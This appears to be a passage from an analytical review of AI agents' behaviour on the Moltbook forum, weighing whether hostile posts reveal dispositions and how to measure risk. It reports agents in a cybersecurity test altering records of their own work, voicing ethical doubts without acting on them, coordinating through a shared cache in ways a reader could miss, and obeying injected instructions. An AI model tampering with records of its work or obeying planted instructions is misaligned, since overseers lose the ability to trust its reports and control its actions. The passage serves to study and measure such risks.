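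Conflict appears in 13.7 percent of comments when the post is hostile and 3.6 percent otherwise. Some of this difference could come from the post's subject, since a divisive subject may attract hostile comments whatever the post's tone. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the tone of otherwise identical posts.

### From an alarming post to a disposition

People who took the manifestos as a warning about AI relied on three assumptions:

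- A model chose the content without a person asking for it.
- The content reflects a disposition, a stable tendency that would also appear in other situations.
- An agent with that disposition would act on it.

The first is doubtful for the famous posts, because operators could write or request them. But a model that writes a manifesto on request may also carry out a harmful request. This would still be a safety problem, although the cause would be obedience to a person rather than the model's own hostility.

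Role-play is the main objection to the second assumption. A model told to play a rebellious machine will write like one, and the text may reveal little about how it behaves in another role. To test this, researchers would need to run the same model with different personas, but on Moltbook they rarely know which model wrote a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues find that only 1.5 percent of agents (roughly 1,600 of 108,490) name a model in their profile. Of these, 89 percent name Claude, and nobody has checked whether the profiles are accurate.

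An alarming post can still be some evidence. How much depends on how often agents without the disposition write such posts. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a hostile disposition, 5 percent of such agents write a manifesto, and 0.5 percent of the others do so as a joke or on request. The odds that the author of a manifesto is hostile are then

(1 / 999) × (0.05 / 0.005) ≈ 1 / 100.

The manifesto makes hostility ten times as likely, but about 99 in 100 authors are harmless. The real rates are unknown.

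Role-play may still be harmful, because a model that can run commands may act in character as well as write in character. The cybersecurity test offers some evidence on whether it would, which bears on the third assumption. According to Simon, at least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering the records of their own work, and investigators found successful alterations in about 7 percent of the records they examined. Stated intentions therefore seem to have been more common than successful actions, though some agents may have tried and failed.

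Expressions of ethical doubt were also an unreliable sign of good behaviour, because the agents that voiced them very rarely changed what they did. A few considered alerting a person, but none did. Simon relies on published accounts, and OpenAI could redact the main one, so the figures may not represent the whole group. He also cautions that a model's description of its motives may not match the process that produced its behaviour.

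To tell whether a post reveals a model's disposition, researchers would need to know exactly which model wrote it and have its full instructions and a log of its actions. They could then repeat the situation without the assigned persona, give the model harmless copies of real tools, and record whether it does what it wrote about.

### Whether low rates are reassuring

Overtly hostile posts make up well under 1 percent of Moltbook by most narrow counts, and *MoltNet* finds less conflict in agents' comments than in people's. These low rates are good evidence that such posts aren't typical, but much weaker evidence that the agents do little harm.

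Studies should report both the share of posts that are harmful and the share of agents that write them, because the two can differ widely. If 10,000 agents write 100 posts each, and 1,000 of them write one hostile post each, only 0.1 percent of posts are hostile, but 10 percent of agents have written one. Harmful posts can also be concentrated in a few accounts, as when ten accounts wrote a fifth of the messages that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as harmful. That would be easier to fix, since removing a few accounts would help a great deal.

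Detecting rare events also requires large samples. If researchers checked 10,000 independent actions and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That might be far too high for an agent that can spend money or delete files. An average over all posts also gives an insult and a stolen password the same weight.

Low rates do not guarantee low exposure either, because agents read far more than they write. If 0.47 percent of posts are hostile, an agent that reads 50 random posts per visit has about a 21 percent chance of seeing at least one hostile post on each visit and about a 90 percent chance over ten visits. Most hostile posts contain no instructions, so seeing one may have no effect. An injected instruction is more dangerous. If 2,000 agents read it and 0.5 percent obey, it compromises ten agents.

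De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation on Moltbook could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through a few highly connected ones. They base this on a mathematical result about networks in which a few members have very many links. But they measured comments per post and subscribers per community, not which agents read which others, so their data do not establish that the forum is vulnerable in this way, though it could be. Their study of the June wiki raises the more concrete concern that whoever writes first can set the wording and names that later agents copy. A toxicity classifier could miss such text because it need not look hostile.

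The cybersecurity test raises the same difficulty. Its agents used the cache to share techniques, assign work and agree on conventions. Much of this could look like ordinary technical discussion to a reader who had no record of what the agents were doing elsewhere.

Researchers could get better evidence by planting harmless test instructions in the feeds of randomly selected agents, with their operators' consent, and logging what each agent read and did next. The share of agents that complied, broken down by model and by the tools each agent could use, would be a better measure of risk than the share of hostile posts.
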